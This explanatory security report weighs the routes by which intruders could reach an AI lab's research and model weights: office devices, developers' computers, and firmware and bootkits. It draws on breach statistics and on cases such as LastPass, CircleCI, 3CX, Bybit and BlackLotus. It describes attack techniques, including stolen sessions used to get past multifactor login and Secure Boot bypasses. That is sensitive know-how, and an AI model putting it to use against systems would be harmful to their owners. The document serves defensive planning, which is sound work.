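In 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Most accounts trace the breach to credentials stolen from a heating contractor, though people often retell it as a hack through the heating system. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full edition of the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, gives Target as an example of a breach through a network connection to a vendor. The thieves could have used the credentials of any vendor with similar access, such as a caterer.

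The other popular story is that hackers got into a casino's network through an internet-connected thermometer in a fish tank and stole data about its biggest gamblers. The only source is Darktrace, a security vendor that sells network monitoring and did not name the casino. The theft may well have happened, but outsiders cannot check whether the hackers got in through the thermometer or only used it later to send the data out. Unless they got in through it, the story does not support the usual lesson that connected devices give attackers a way into a network.

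### How intrusions usually begin

Verizon and Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, publish the best-known annual figures on how intruders get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* counts only the company's own 2025 investigations in which it could identify how the intruders got in.

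| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deceiving someone in a live conversation | 6% | 11% (voice) |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| A foothold left by another intruder | No separate figure | 10% |
| Malicious or compromised websites | No separate figure | 8% |
| Insiders | Excluded | 6% |
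| Compromise of a third party | Counted separately | 5% |

Neither company gives a figure for printers or cameras, because both sort intrusions by method. Of Microsoft's three devices, the unpatched one would count as a software flaw, and the two with default passwords might count as misused credentials. Intrusions that began at office devices could therefore be spread across several of these figures.

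Other details suggest that the share is small. The flaws that Mandiant saw intruders exploit most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, all business software that runs on servers. The breaches Verizon recorded mostly affected servers and people. User devices and network equipment were each affected in 5 percent of breaches where the type is known. If Verizon counts printers and cameras in those two groups, then they and all laptops, mobile phones, routers and firewalls together were affected in at most 10 percent of those breaches. These figures cover anything affected during a breach, so the share that started at a printer must be smaller still.

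Mandiant also found that intruders had added their own hardware in 1.0 percent of cases. That category covers devices that someone brings in and connects, such as a small computer plugged into a network socket. It would not normally include a hacked office printer, so the figure does not count intrusions like the one Microsoft found.

Third parties, by contrast, were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent a year earlier, according to Verizon. That figure includes flaws in vendor-supplied software, so it covers much more than cases like Target and Verkada. Still, for a lab, those two cases are better read as warnings about what its suppliers can reach, which is a more common problem than thermostats and cameras.

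Large counts of hacked cameras can also mislead. The owner of a hijacked camera or modem has a security problem, but the hijacker may want the device for attacks on others and have no interest in the owner's files. In 2016 criminals used malware called Mirai to take over internet-connected cameras and home routers. CERT-EU notes that such takeovers were traditionally associated with flooding other organisations' websites with traffic. Verizon describes intruders similarly turning outdated wireless modems into relays for attacks elsewhere. Between June and October 2025, it found 45,000 to 50,000 of these outdated modems with a management page open to the internet.

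These base rates also apply better to ordinary victims than to an AI lab. Most of the breaches in Verizon's industry summaries had a financial motive. Espionage was the motive for only 3 percent of breaches in finance and insurance, but 15 percent in manufacturing. A state that wants a lab's research can spend months on a route that a ransomware gang would find too slow.

### Why the count may be too low

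To find out whether an intruder used a laptop, investigators can usually check its security software and centrally stored logs, which most printers and cameras lack. An intruder may leave traces in a printer's or camera's memory, but someone has to think to look there before the device restarts or overwrites them.

Mandiant describes why intrusions into routers, firewalls and VPN equipment are hard to detect. Many of these devices cannot run companies' security software, and they have little room to store logs. Security teams often lack a full list of them and leave their logs out of central monitoring. A team that suspects an intrusion may find too little evidence to confirm it. Mandiant was not writing about printers, but a typical office printer has the same weaknesses, and security teams have less reason to watch it.

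Spies also tend to go undetected for longer than most logs are kept. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Google Cloud's post announcing Mandiant's findings, reports a median time before discovery of 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage. Mandiant recommends keeping logs of security events for at least 90 days. A company that kept its printer logs for only 90 days and found a spy on day 122 would have lost the first 32 days of evidence, including the record of the break-in.

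Some intruders choose devices for this reason. Mandiant describes a Chinese-linked espionage group, UNC5221, that concentrated on equipment without EDR software and avoided actions likely to raise an alarm. In 2025 the group exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months. Mandiant expects intruders to work more from such equipment as companies get better at monitoring ordinary computers.

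An example with invented numbers shows how far poor evidence could distort the count. Suppose 5 of every 100 intrusions start at an office device, and investigators can trace only 20 percent of those to their start, compared with 80 percent of the others. For every 100 intrusions, they would record one that started at an office device and 76 that started elsewhere, so the office-device share would appear to be 1.3 percent instead of 5 percent.

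Secrecy lowers the count further. Verizon acknowledges that it often lacks details of an incident, partly because victims keep them private. RAND's experts thought most of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public. Microsoft noticed the 2019 intrusions because it was watching the hackers' own systems. Few victims can do that, and a spy who copies documents from a printer and leaves may give nobody a reason to investigate.

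Investigators have found many intrusions through routers and VPN equipment, even though those devices keep logs as poor as a printer's. If printers were nearly as common a way in, Mandiant and its competitors would probably have found more cases by now. Intruders also have good reason to prefer VPN equipment, because it has to be reachable from the internet to work. A printer normally sits behind the firewall, where an outsider cannot reach it directly unless someone has exposed it. The true number of intrusions through office devices is probably higher than the public record suggests, but it would have to be many times higher to rival the number through software flaws on servers or stolen credentials.

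### The case for and against securing every device

The case for securing every device depends on how many of these intrusions it would have prevented.

| Case | Where the intruder got in | Would securing the victim's own office devices have kept the intruder out? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | Phone, printer and video decoder | Yes, at those devices |
| Akira webcam | Remote desktop service | No, though it could have hindered the ransomware |
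| Verkada, 2021 | Administrator account at the vendor | No |
| Neighbouring Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi that accepted a password alone | No, though checking each device that joined might have |
| Target, 2013 | Contractor's credentials | No |
| Casino fish tank | Thermometer, by one vendor's account | Yes, if the account is right |

Engineers who put device security first can fairly point out that the one solid case of attackers getting in through an office device involves a state group, the kind of attacker an AI lab worries about most. That group needed only a default password or a missed update. The Akira case also supports these engineers in part, because good security on the server was not enough when a camera on the same network had none.

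But a lab that had perfectly secured its printers and cameras would still have been open to most of these intrusions, and it would have had less time to deal with stolen credentials, exposed servers, suppliers' access or malware on developers' machines. The base rates also support putting those other risks first, even after a generous allowance for undetected cases.

The evidence best supports taking basic precautions with every device and reserving more demanding ones for a few. A lab should know what is on its network, replace default passwords, install updates and put office devices where they can reach almost nothing else. Separation offers especially good protection for the effort because it works even when the lab doesn't know every device's flaws. It would have made it harder for Strontium to move from the printer to other devices, and for Akira to use the webcam to encrypt files.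 Meeting-room cameras and microphones still need stricter rules, since separation does not stop them from recording.

Better data could change this judgement. Incident responders could record the type of device where each intrusion began, separately from the method used, and publish how often they could not identify the device. They could also report whether they examined the victim's printers and cameras, because a lack of evidence means little if those devices were never checked.

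Labs could also inspect devices without waiting for an incident. If examiners checked 300 randomly chosen office devices and found no compromise, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 devices could still have up to 50 compromised ones. The result would also depend on whether examiners could recognise altered firmware, which is hard when a device offers no reliable way to inspect its firmware.

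Microsoft recommends including connected devices in exercises where a company's own testers play the attacker. A lab could give its testers control of an ordinary printer and see how far into the network they get. If they repeatedly reach research code, the lab has a strong reason to spend more on securing its office devices, even if such intrusions are rare elsewhere.

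## Intrusions through developers' computers

In 2019 Microsoft caught Strontium while the group was still searching for accounts with more privileges than it could get from a printer or an office phone. An intruder who starts on a developer's computer can often skip that search. In three well-documented cases from 2022 to 2025, intruders got from a developer's computer to customers' data or money in less than three weeks. In a fourth, they started on an employee's personal computer and reached the systems that build the company's software.

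### Why a developer's computer is worth more than a printer

A developer's computer is usually signed in to many services at once, so it holds many cookies and tokens that let a thief in without a password. Malware that copies them after the developer logs in can also get the thief past multifactor authentication, because a service usually doesn't ask for the second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, again until the session ends.

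A developer's computer holds working copies of source code and keys that her programs use to reach other systems. A printer may store recent documents and a password for emailing scans, but it seldom needs access to code or to production, the live systems that serve customers.

Developers also have to run unfamiliar software, often every day. If a researcher installs a package for plotting training results, and that package depends on forty others, code written by dozens of strangers runs with her permissions. Running so much new software also makes malware harder to spot, because security tools that flagged every new program or unfamiliar server would interrupt her constantly.

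Security software was running on at least two of the computers in these cases, but it stopped neither intrusion.

### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault" that opens with one master password. The fullest account of its 2022 breach is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The breach involved a company computer and an employee's own computer.

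On 11 August 2022 the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) raised an alert because someone using a LastPass developer's account had tried to run commands the account had no permission for. Investigators traced the activity to the developer's company MacBook. The intruder had used it to reach the company's development systems and copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories.

The intruder got past multifactor authentication by letting the developer sign in and then using that access, which LastPass calls a "tailgate" approach. The intruder needed no further privileges, according to a company finding quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The laptop had EDR software, but a LastPass statement quoted by The Stack says someone had tampered with it and it raised no alarm. A scheduled operating system upgrade then overwrote logs, and LastPass never found out how the intruder had got onto the laptop.

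On 12 August, as LastPass opened its investigation, an intruder took over the home desktop of a senior engineer in the United States. The engineer privately used the computer to run Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The intruder used a known serious flaw in the engineer's version of Plex to install a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password.

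Reading LastPass's customer backups required an AWS access key and a storage key. The intruder already had an encrypted copy of the storage key from the stolen source code. Only four senior employees had the decryption key, so LastPass thought the storage key was safe and did not replace it. LastPass did replace the AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August, but on 20 August the intruder exported the engineer's work vault, which contained both the access key and the decryption key.

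AWS logs show that the intruder copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September. The backups contained the email addresses of 1.6 million UK customers, along with many names, phone numbers and postal addresses. The intruder also took the encrypted contents of 1.2 million UK customers' vaults. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had decrypted the vaults, but a thief with the files can keep guessing weak master passwords indefinitely.

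LastPass employees could enter the company's internal network remotely only from a company laptop, through a VPN and with multifactor authentication. But they could open their work vaults over the internet from any computer, so the keys to the backups were easier to reach than the network. The vault required a second proof of identity, which the intruder bypassed with a stolen cookie that marked the engineer's computer as trusted. LastPass also let staff link their work and personal vaults, so one master password opened both.

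The first alert about the backups came on 15 October, more than three weeks after the copying had ended. It went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at LastPass's sister company, and nobody was sure who should deal with it. LastPass's security team learned of it on 2 November.

In *03-01-2023* (Toubba, 2023), a statement to customers titled with its date, LastPass's chief executive wrote that no defect in a LastPass product had caused either incident. That is generous to the company, because it had promoted linking vaults as a feature to its business customers since 2019. The ICO held LastPass responsible for allowing employees to link vaults and use personal devices, and fined it £1.2 million. It judged that requiring company devices would have made the theft much less likely but not impossible, since the intruder had also got into a company MacBook.

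### CircleCI, December 2022

CircleCI runs a service that automatically builds and tests its customers' software. To do this it stores many of their keys, so an attacker who breaks into CircleCI may be able to break into its customers' systems too.

In its incident report, CircleCI (2023) dates the compromise of an engineer's laptop to 16 December 2022. CircleCI doesn't say who owned the laptop, but it was probably a company machine, because the company's antivirus software apparently covered it. The antivirus missed the malware, which copied a session that had already passed two-factor login. The intruder then used that session from another location to pose as the engineer.

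The CircleCI engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, which let the intruder explore CircleCI's systems on 19 December and copy customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but programs need the encryption keys to use that data, and the intruder extracted the keys from a running program.

A customer alerted CircleCI on 29 December, a week after the theft. By 4 January CircleCI had worked out how the intruder got in, and it told all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. When it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it that the theft had led to break-ins on other systems. The other customers still had a lot of work to do replacing their secrets. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives the time to repair as 673 hours, or about four weeks.

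CircleCI wrote that the attacker got in through one employee's laptop, but that "a security incident is a systems failure". It afterwards cut the number of employees with production access and made those who kept it authenticate again before using it, so that a stolen session alone would no longer be enough to reach production.

### 3CX, 2022–2023

3CX makes software for business phone calls and has more than 600,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2023). In 2022 one of its employees installed X_TRADER, a financial trading program, on his personal computer. The program's maker, Trading Technologies, had reportedly retired it in 2020 but still offered it for download. Hackers had put malware in the installer.

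The usual precautions might not have protected the employee. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the installer came from Trading Technologies' own website and carried a valid digital signature in the company's name. The malware gave the hackers full control of the computer, and Mandiant thinks they used it to steal the employee's 3CX credentials. Two days later they entered 3CX's network through its VPN. They moved through the network collecting more credentials, and eventually gained control of the systems that build the Windows and Mac versions of 3CX's desktop app.

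3CX then distributed an app containing the hackers' code to its own customers, and disclosed this in late March 2023. Mandiant had not seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another before. The company is highly confident that the hackers had links to North Korea. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, notes that the hackers affected only a subset of customers' systems and then concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency companies.

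John Pescatore, an editor at the security training organisation SANS, blamed 3CX's remote access, which accepted a reusable password from a personal computer. He argued that the chain of attacks would never have started if 3CX had enforced strong authentication. This probably goes too far, since hackers with full control of a computer might have stolen a live session instead, as happened at CircleCI. But stronger authentication would have made the stolen password useless by itself.

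Checking suppliers would not have helped 3CX either. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that a Trading Technologies spokesperson said the company had no relationship with 3CX. A review of the software that 3CX bought would have missed a program that an employee had installed at home.

### Bybit and Safe, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange. They got in through a developer's computer at another company, Safe, whose wallet software Bybit used. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published this finding by the wallet team a week later, and reported that outside researchers had found no flaws in Safe's source code.

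The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) covers Safe's later report, which drew on Mandiant's investigation. Safe's report dates the compromise to 4 February, when the developer downloaded a project disguised as a stock investment simulator, probably because the hackers had tricked him. He was one of "the very few personnel" with higher access.

The hackers entered Safe's AWS systems the next day, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*. They tried and failed to register their own multifactor authentication device, so they used the developer's active sessions. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe required a fresh multifactor login every 12 hours. The hackers therefore had to work when the developer did, which also made them harder to notice.

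The attackers studied the system for 12 days and then altered the code of Safe's website. Ledger Insights and heise online date the change to 17 February, but The Hacker News reports that the altered code was on the site from 19 to 21 February.

Bybit required several people to approve a transfer from the wallet. The altered website showed these signers what looked like a routine internal transfer, while working normally for everyone else. According to NCC Group, a security company, the request the signers approved actually gave the hackers control of the wallet.

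Two-party approval of access to an AI lab's weights could fail in the same way if both approvers rely on a web page that an intruder can change. Each approver needs an independent way to check the request.

CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that Safe also gave few people privileged access and required several reviews before a change to production. But The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* describes how the hackers could alter files directly in Safe's cloud storage. A review of source code can't catch changes made there.

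None of these accounts states whether Safe or the developer owned the laptop. How the hackers got onto it is less certain than the rest of the attack, because they removed their malware and erased the record of their commands. Ledger Insights reasonably asked why the developer could not confirm having downloaded the project.

### What the cases have in common

The four cases involved five computers.

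| Computer | Owner | What the intruder used | Time from compromise to the main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass developer's laptop | Company | The developer's own login | Unknown |
| LastPass engineer's desktop | Employee | Master password and trusted-device cookie | 7 days until copying began |
| CircleCI engineer's laptop | Probably company | Session that had passed two-factor login | 6 days |
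| 3CX employee's computer | Employee | Work credentials | 2 days to enter the network; longer to reach the build systems |
| Safe developer's laptop | Not stated | Live cloud sessions | 17 days |

#### Computers outside company management

Two of the five computers clearly belonged to employees. The harmful software on both was unrelated to work, and the employer could not control whether it was installed or updated. An inventory of the office network would not include either computer, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to secure every device.

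A lab can close most of this gap fairly cheaply by accepting logins only from computers it manages. LastPass has since issued company devices to all its staff and banned work on personal ones, finishing at the end of 2024, more than two years after the breach.

But at least one, and probably two, of the other three computers belonged to the company. A ban on personal devices would have prevented the LastPass engineer's home computer from exposing the backups, and might have kept the hackers out of 3CX. It would not have protected the source code on LastPass's development systems or the customer keys at CircleCI.

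#### Sessions that work on any computer

At CircleCI and Safe, the intruders used sessions that had already passed multifactor authentication. The LastPass intruder instead used a trusted-device cookie to skip the second proof of identity, but still needed the master password. Google Cloud's *H2 2025 Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2025) describes other attacks in which financially motivated thieves used stolen session cookies to get past multifactor authentication and into companies' cloud systems.

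Shorter sessions help less when an intruder keeps access to the laptop. If an intruder steals a cookie and then loses access to the laptop, a 12-hour limit ends the intrusion within 12 hours. At Safe, the malware apparently stayed on the laptop, so the hackers could take a new session each time the developer signed in. The limit restricted the hours they could work but did not stop the theft.

A service could also require a fresh login whenever a session moves to an internet address belonging to a data centre or VPN provider. This might have stopped the intruders at both CircleCI and Safe, since CircleCI's list of its intruder's addresses includes some of this kind and the hackers at Safe used a commercial VPN. However, staff who travel or use VPNs themselves would have to log in more often. Binding each session to one device's hardware would be stricter, but it wouldn't stop an intruder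 who works through the developer's own computer.

#### One person's access to production

At all four companies, an intruder could do a lot with one person's access. The CircleCI engineer could create production tokens alone, and the Safe developer's sessions were enough to change a live website. LastPass required several keys to access its backups, but two of them were in the same vault and the intruder had already stolen the third in encrypted form.

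Giving fewer people this kind of access reduces the number of computers that an intruder can usefully attack. It also makes each of those people a more obvious target. According to Computer Weekly, LastPass said that the intruder targeted one of the four engineers with the decryption key because the company's data centres were well protected. A lab that lets only a handful of engineers access its weights should therefore expect attacks on their home computers, and should prevent any engineer acting alone from copying the weights.

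The losses would also differ at an AI lab. The 14 repositories stolen from LastPass were mostly a step towards the customer backups, but a lab's repositories could hold the research insights that the thief came for, in which case the theft would be complete before anyone touched a production system. The customer backups are a closer parallel to model weights. The intruder spent about five weeks copying the backups, and the first alert came only after the copying had stopped. The time it takes to copy that much data helps defenders only if they are monitoring for large transfers.

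### Are developers' computers a more common way in than printers?

They probably are, at least at companies that write software, but these cases can't prove it because famous breaches with unusually good public accounts aren't a random sample.

Companies are also likely to discover and explain intrusions through developers' computers. The intruders erased evidence from laptops at both LastPass and Safe, but cloud logs still recorded what they did with the stolen access, a kind of record that intrusions through printers seldom leave.

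Outsiders could also notice some of these breaches. A customer alerted CircleCI, security companies exposed the malicious 3CX app, and the loss of $1.5 billion from an exchange was obvious. Outsiders would be less likely to notice someone copying an AI lab's research notes, because no customer would lose money or find malware.

By contrast, Google Cloud reports that one group of intruders went undetected for 393 days on average by using equipment that can't run EDR software. The published cases therefore probably over-represent laptops relative to devices that nobody monitors. The fourfold difference in tracing from the earlier hypothetical example would be enough to explain why there are four well-documented laptop cases and only one device case, Microsoft's.

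The annual figures don't settle the question either. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that compromised identities played a part in 83 percent of the cloud compromises it studied in the second half of 2025, but that figure includes cases in which callers tricked people over the phone, and Google Cloud does not break it down by device. Verizon found that user devices were affected in only 5 percent of breaches, which seems to suggest that few intrusions come through them. That figure may be too low, because a company that sees a stolen password used on its server may never examine the home computer it was stolen from.

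Attackers' behavior is better evidence. North Korean groups have repeatedly targeted developers, and The Hacker News reports that the group behind the Bybit theft had earlier approached developers at cryptocurrency exchanges on Telegram and asked for help with a project containing malware. Attackers with a choice of methods would be unlikely to keep using one that seldom worked. They can also reach a developer from anywhere through a message or a download, while most office printers sit behind a firewall.

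It is still unknown how much more often intruders get in through developers' computers than through printers. The difference could be smaller for a lab facing a patient intelligence service than for a cryptocurrency company facing thieves. But a lab can set priorities without knowing it, because even if intruders used printers just as often, a printer on a separate network would give them little, while a researcher's laptop might already contain the code they wanted.

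## Compromised firmware in computers and servers

A company that finds malware on a laptop usually wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system. This removes most malware, probably including the kinds that intruders put on the engineers' laptops at CircleCI and Safe. It fails if the intruder has altered the firmware, which isn't on the disk.

Nearly all PCs and servers use firmware built to a standard called UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface). Schneier (2022), in *New UEFI Rootkit*, quotes an article explaining that this firmware sits on a chip soldered to the motherboard, where it is hard to inspect or patch. The firmware runs before everything else, so malicious code in it can change the operating system as it loads and disable security software before it starts. Most security software scans files on the disk and may never check the chip. The Russian security company Kaspersky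 added a firmware scanner to its products only in 2019.

Removing malicious firmware is also difficult. ESET's *LoJax* (2018), a report on the first such malware found on a victim's computer, explains that someone has to either rewrite the chip by hand with a clean copy made for that motherboard or replace the motherboard. A lab can throw away a suspect laptop but would be reluctant to throw away a server full of AI chips.

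Intruders seldom first get into a network through compromised firmware, because they usually need administrator rights or physical access before they can alter it. They alter it to stay in and avoid detection. That is much more useful to a spy who wants to read a lab's research for years than it was to the CircleCI intruder, who copied customers' keys within six days.

### How a computer starts and what Secure Boot checks

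A computer starts in stages, and the program at each stage loads the next. Secure Boot, a UEFI feature, checks a program's digital signature before the firmware runs it. It uses an allow list of certificates and files to trust and a deny list of ones to refuse. A file on the deny list can't run even if its signature is valid.

| Stage | What happens | What checks the code |
|---|---|---|
| First firmware code | The processor begins running code from the chip | Not Secure Boot; some computers have a separate check built into the hardware |
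| Rest of the firmware | It prepares the memory, disks and other parts, and loads drivers for them | Secure Boot checks drivers from add-in cards but generally trusts those already on the chip |
| Boot loader | The firmware loads a small program from the disk or the network, which starts the operating system | Secure Boot, using its two lists |
| Core of the operating system | The boot loader loads Windows or Linux | The boot loader |
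| Drivers and security software | The operating system loads them | The operating system |

Intruders can insert malware into the boot sequence by changing the code on the chip (a firmware implant) or the boot loader on the disk (a bootkit). ESET notes that a bootkit can do almost as much as a firmware implant but is easier to find, because it sits on an ordinary part of the disk. Using a bootkit lets the intruder avoid the protections around the chip, but wiping the whole disk typically removes it.

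ESET recommended Secure Boot as the first defence against LoJax because LoJax was not properly signed. That advice is doubtful, since LoJax was stored on the firmware chip, and Secure Boot on most computers doesn't check the code there. The separate hardware check in the table's first row is better suited to stopping a firmware implant.

### Firmware implants found in real use

ESET revealed LoJax in September 2018. Hackers had used parts of it against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. ESET linked it with high confidence to APT28, the Russian group behind the printer case Microsoft reported and the attack through the neighbours' Wi-Fi. ESET itself does not tie hacking groups to governments.

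ESET confirmed at least one case in which the hackers had written LoJax to the chip. They could do this only where the chip's protections were flawed or wrongly configured, and the flaw they exploited affected only older hardware. ESET found LoJax on a couple of computers without any of the group's other tools, and inferred that the group sometimes kept LoJax as a backup way to regain access to a network.

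Kaspersky found the next implant, MosaicRegressor, which Dark Reading (2020) called the second sighting of its kind. Kaspersky's scanner detected a third, MoonBounce, in spring 2021, and the company published its analysis in 2022. It found MoonBounce on a single machine, and related malware on several others in the same network. The hackers had altered an existing part of the firmware instead of adding a new one. The malware that MoonBounce loaded ran only in memory, so it left nothing on the disk.

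Kaspersky attributed MoonBounce, with medium to high confidence, to the Chinese-speaking group APT41 or a close affiliate. Partly because the hackers had been collecting information from particular machines, Kaspersky concluded that they wanted a lasting foothold for espionage. It could not establish how they had reached the firmware but assumed they had done so remotely.

Hackers used a fourth implant, CosmicStrand, mainly against private individuals in China, with rare cases in Vietnam, Iran and Russia, according to a Kaspersky announcement carried by Zawya. Kaspersky attributed the implant to an unidentified Chinese-speaking group.

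### Bootkits found in real use

BlackLotus is the best-known bootkit, partly because anyone could buy it. Its sellers had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. In March 2023, ESET confirmed that it was real and could get past Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 computer. ESET named no victims and had found few copies, so it thought that few groups were using BlackLotus yet. States are no longer the only attackers who can get a bootkit, since $5,000 is well within the budget of the individual professional hackers in RAND's OC2 category.

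The US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) puts the risk from BlackLotus between the views of organisations that called it unstoppable and those that thought Microsoft's updates had dealt with it. The guide also says BlackLotus is often wrongly described as firmware malware. Microsoft stresses that an attacker needs privileged or physical access to install BlackLotus, so it is not a way to gain initial access.

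In October 2026 Kaspersky described a successor, BlackX, in *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026). Hackers had aimed it at diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan early that year. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that Kaspersky suspects APT41. The hackers already had administrator rights when they deployed BlackX, and how they first got in is unknown. Haberler's *Kaspersky, Orta Asya'daki diplomatik kuruluşları hedef alan BlackX'i tespit etti* (2026), a Turkish news report, states that Kaspersky says its software blocked the attack. The case is firm evidence that a capable group tried to use a bootkit, but weaker evidence of what the group gained.

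### Laboratory demonstrations

Researchers have also found many ways past Secure Boot that no attacker is known to have used. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identifies 11 Microsoft-signed boot loaders with flaws about a decade old. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws*, reports that these loaders are now revoked. The firmware security company Binarly (2026) reports that Microsoft added 14 entries to the deny list in 2025 because of a flaw in another program it had signed.

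The implants and bootkits described above as real attacks were all built for Windows, but AI clusters mostly run Linux. Hive Security, a security blog, lists Bootkitty, from 2024, as the first UEFI bootkit for Linux and classes it as a proof of concept. Bootkitty is evidence that the technique can work on Linux, but not that anyone has used it against a cluster.

### The management controller in a server

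Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and it keeps running when the server is switched off but still plugged in. Administrators can use it from another building to turn the server on and off, check its temperature, view its screen output and install an operating system.

AI clusters are so large that they depend on these controllers. In a training run on thousands of servers, some will fail, and technicians can't visit each one. The operator's software can instead use a stuck server's controller to restart it, or to reinstall its operating system and return it to service.

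An intruder who controls a BMC gains the same powers. They could start the server with their own operating system or switch off machines in the middle of a training run. On some servers they could also replace the main firmware. Reinstalling Linux would not remove the intruder, and security software running on Linux would detect little of what the controller was doing. Whether the intruder could copy model weights depends on the server's design and on how the lab encrypts its disks.

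Attackers have exploited at least one flaw of this kind. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. MegaRAC is BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let anyone who could reach a controller over the network bypass its login. CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, so outsiders can't tell how often attackers used the flaw or why.

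Unlike the bootkits, the MegaRAC flaw could let an attacker into a server without already having administrator rights. The attacker still had to reach the controller, which a lab can make hard by putting its controllers on a separate management network that only a few administrators' computers can access. Those computers then become as attractive a target as the Safe developer's laptop, because each can reach every server in the cluster.

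### Old signatures, test keys and expiring certificates

Secure Boot is only as good as its lists and keys, which have failed in several ways.

#### Flawed boot loaders that stay trusted

BlackLotus and BlackX both exploited a flaw called Baton Drop in older versions of Windows' boot loader. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2022 but did not add the older versions to Secure Boot's deny list. An intruder could therefore install an old copy on a fully updated computer, and Secure Boot would accept it because Microsoft's signature was still valid.

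Revoking the old versions is difficult. The NSA wrote that there were more vulnerable boot loaders than the deny list had room for. Blocking them can also stop older recovery disks from working, which an IT team might discover only when it needs one. In 2023, Microsoft therefore left administrators to decide whether to turn on the stronger protections. Kaspersky's researchers think the BlackX hackers counted on few organisations having turned them on. In early 2026, four years after the fix, the hackers still considered the flaw worth building a new bootkit around.

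#### Test keys in finished products

The computer's maker installs the platform key, which is at the top of Secure Boot's chain of trust. Whoever holds the key's private half can decide who may change the allow and deny lists. In 2024 Binarly reported that manufacturers had sold hundreds of models with AMI's test keys still in place, even though the keys were labeled as not to be trusted. Binarly called the problem PKfail.

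The private half of one key had also leaked, and Binarly says in a later talk that it had been available on GitHub for six months. On an affected computer, an intruder with administrator rights and the leaked key could add their own malware to the allow list. Secure Boot would still appear to be on, so a posture check that covered only that setting would pass the computer. PKfail was a weakness that researchers found, not a known attack. Administrators could not fix it by changing settings, so the maker had to supply new firmware with a proper key.

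#### The certificates of 2011

Most PCs' allow lists contain certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Many Linux servers rely on them too, because the common versions of Linux use a boot loader signed by Microsoft. The certificates began to expire in June 2026, and the one for the Windows boot loader expired on 19 October. Microsoft has issued replacements dated 2023, which reach many computers through Windows updates, but some machines first need new firmware from their maker.

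A computer that has only the old certificates still starts, but it can't accept boot loaders or additions to the deny list that Microsoft signs only with the newer keys. As more flaws are found, it will miss more fixes.

The expiry of the old certificates also does not solve the Baton Drop problem. According to Kaspersky's researchers, the vulnerable boot loaders keep loading unless someone puts the old certificate on the deny list. A lab should therefore check both whether each machine has the new certificates and whether it still trusts the old ones.

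AI clusters have an easier option than most offices. The NSA says administrators of machines that run only Linux can remove the certificate for Windows' boot loader from the allow list. Those machines will then refuse every vulnerable Windows boot loader, including any not yet identified.

The NSA has gone further in internal trials, replacing the standard certificates with its own. This stopped threats like BlackLotus before anyone had discovered them, but the agency thinks replacing them takes too much work for most organisations and can be automated only on a narrow range of products. A lab with thousands of identical servers and a strong engineering team might be an exception.

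### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Few cases are known partly because intruders rarely use firmware implants. ESET was confident that APT28 used LoJax rarely compared with its other tools, and Kaspersky found MoonBounce on one machine. Both companies sell products that look for this malware, so they have a strong incentive to publicise what they find. Intruders also have good reasons to prefer easier methods, such as using a stolen session cookie. A firmware implant has to suit the victim's hardware, and a mistake can leave the computer unable to start, which draws attention.

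But several of these tools were in use for years before a detailed public report appeared.

| Malware | In use or on sale since at least | Publicly described | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPecter | 2012 | 2021 | 9 years |
| CosmicStrand | Late 2016 | 2022 | More than 5 years |
| LoJax | Early 2017 | 2018 | More than a year |
| MoonBounce | Spring 2021 | Early 2022 | Less than a year |
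| BlackLotus | October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 months |
| BlackX | Early 2026 | October 2026 | 7 to 9 months |

ESET found the ESPecter bootkit alongside software that records keystrokes and steals documents, according to TechRadar's *This bootkit has been used to backdoor Windows devices*. The date given for LoJax is that of its ordinary Windows component, and the firmware implant may be more recent. MoonBounce may be older than its first detection, because the hackers had been running some of the campaign's servers since March 2020.

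The table shows shorter delays for recent malware, perhaps only because it can't yet include malware that takes many years to find. An implant installed in 2022 that takes nine years to find won't appear until 2031.

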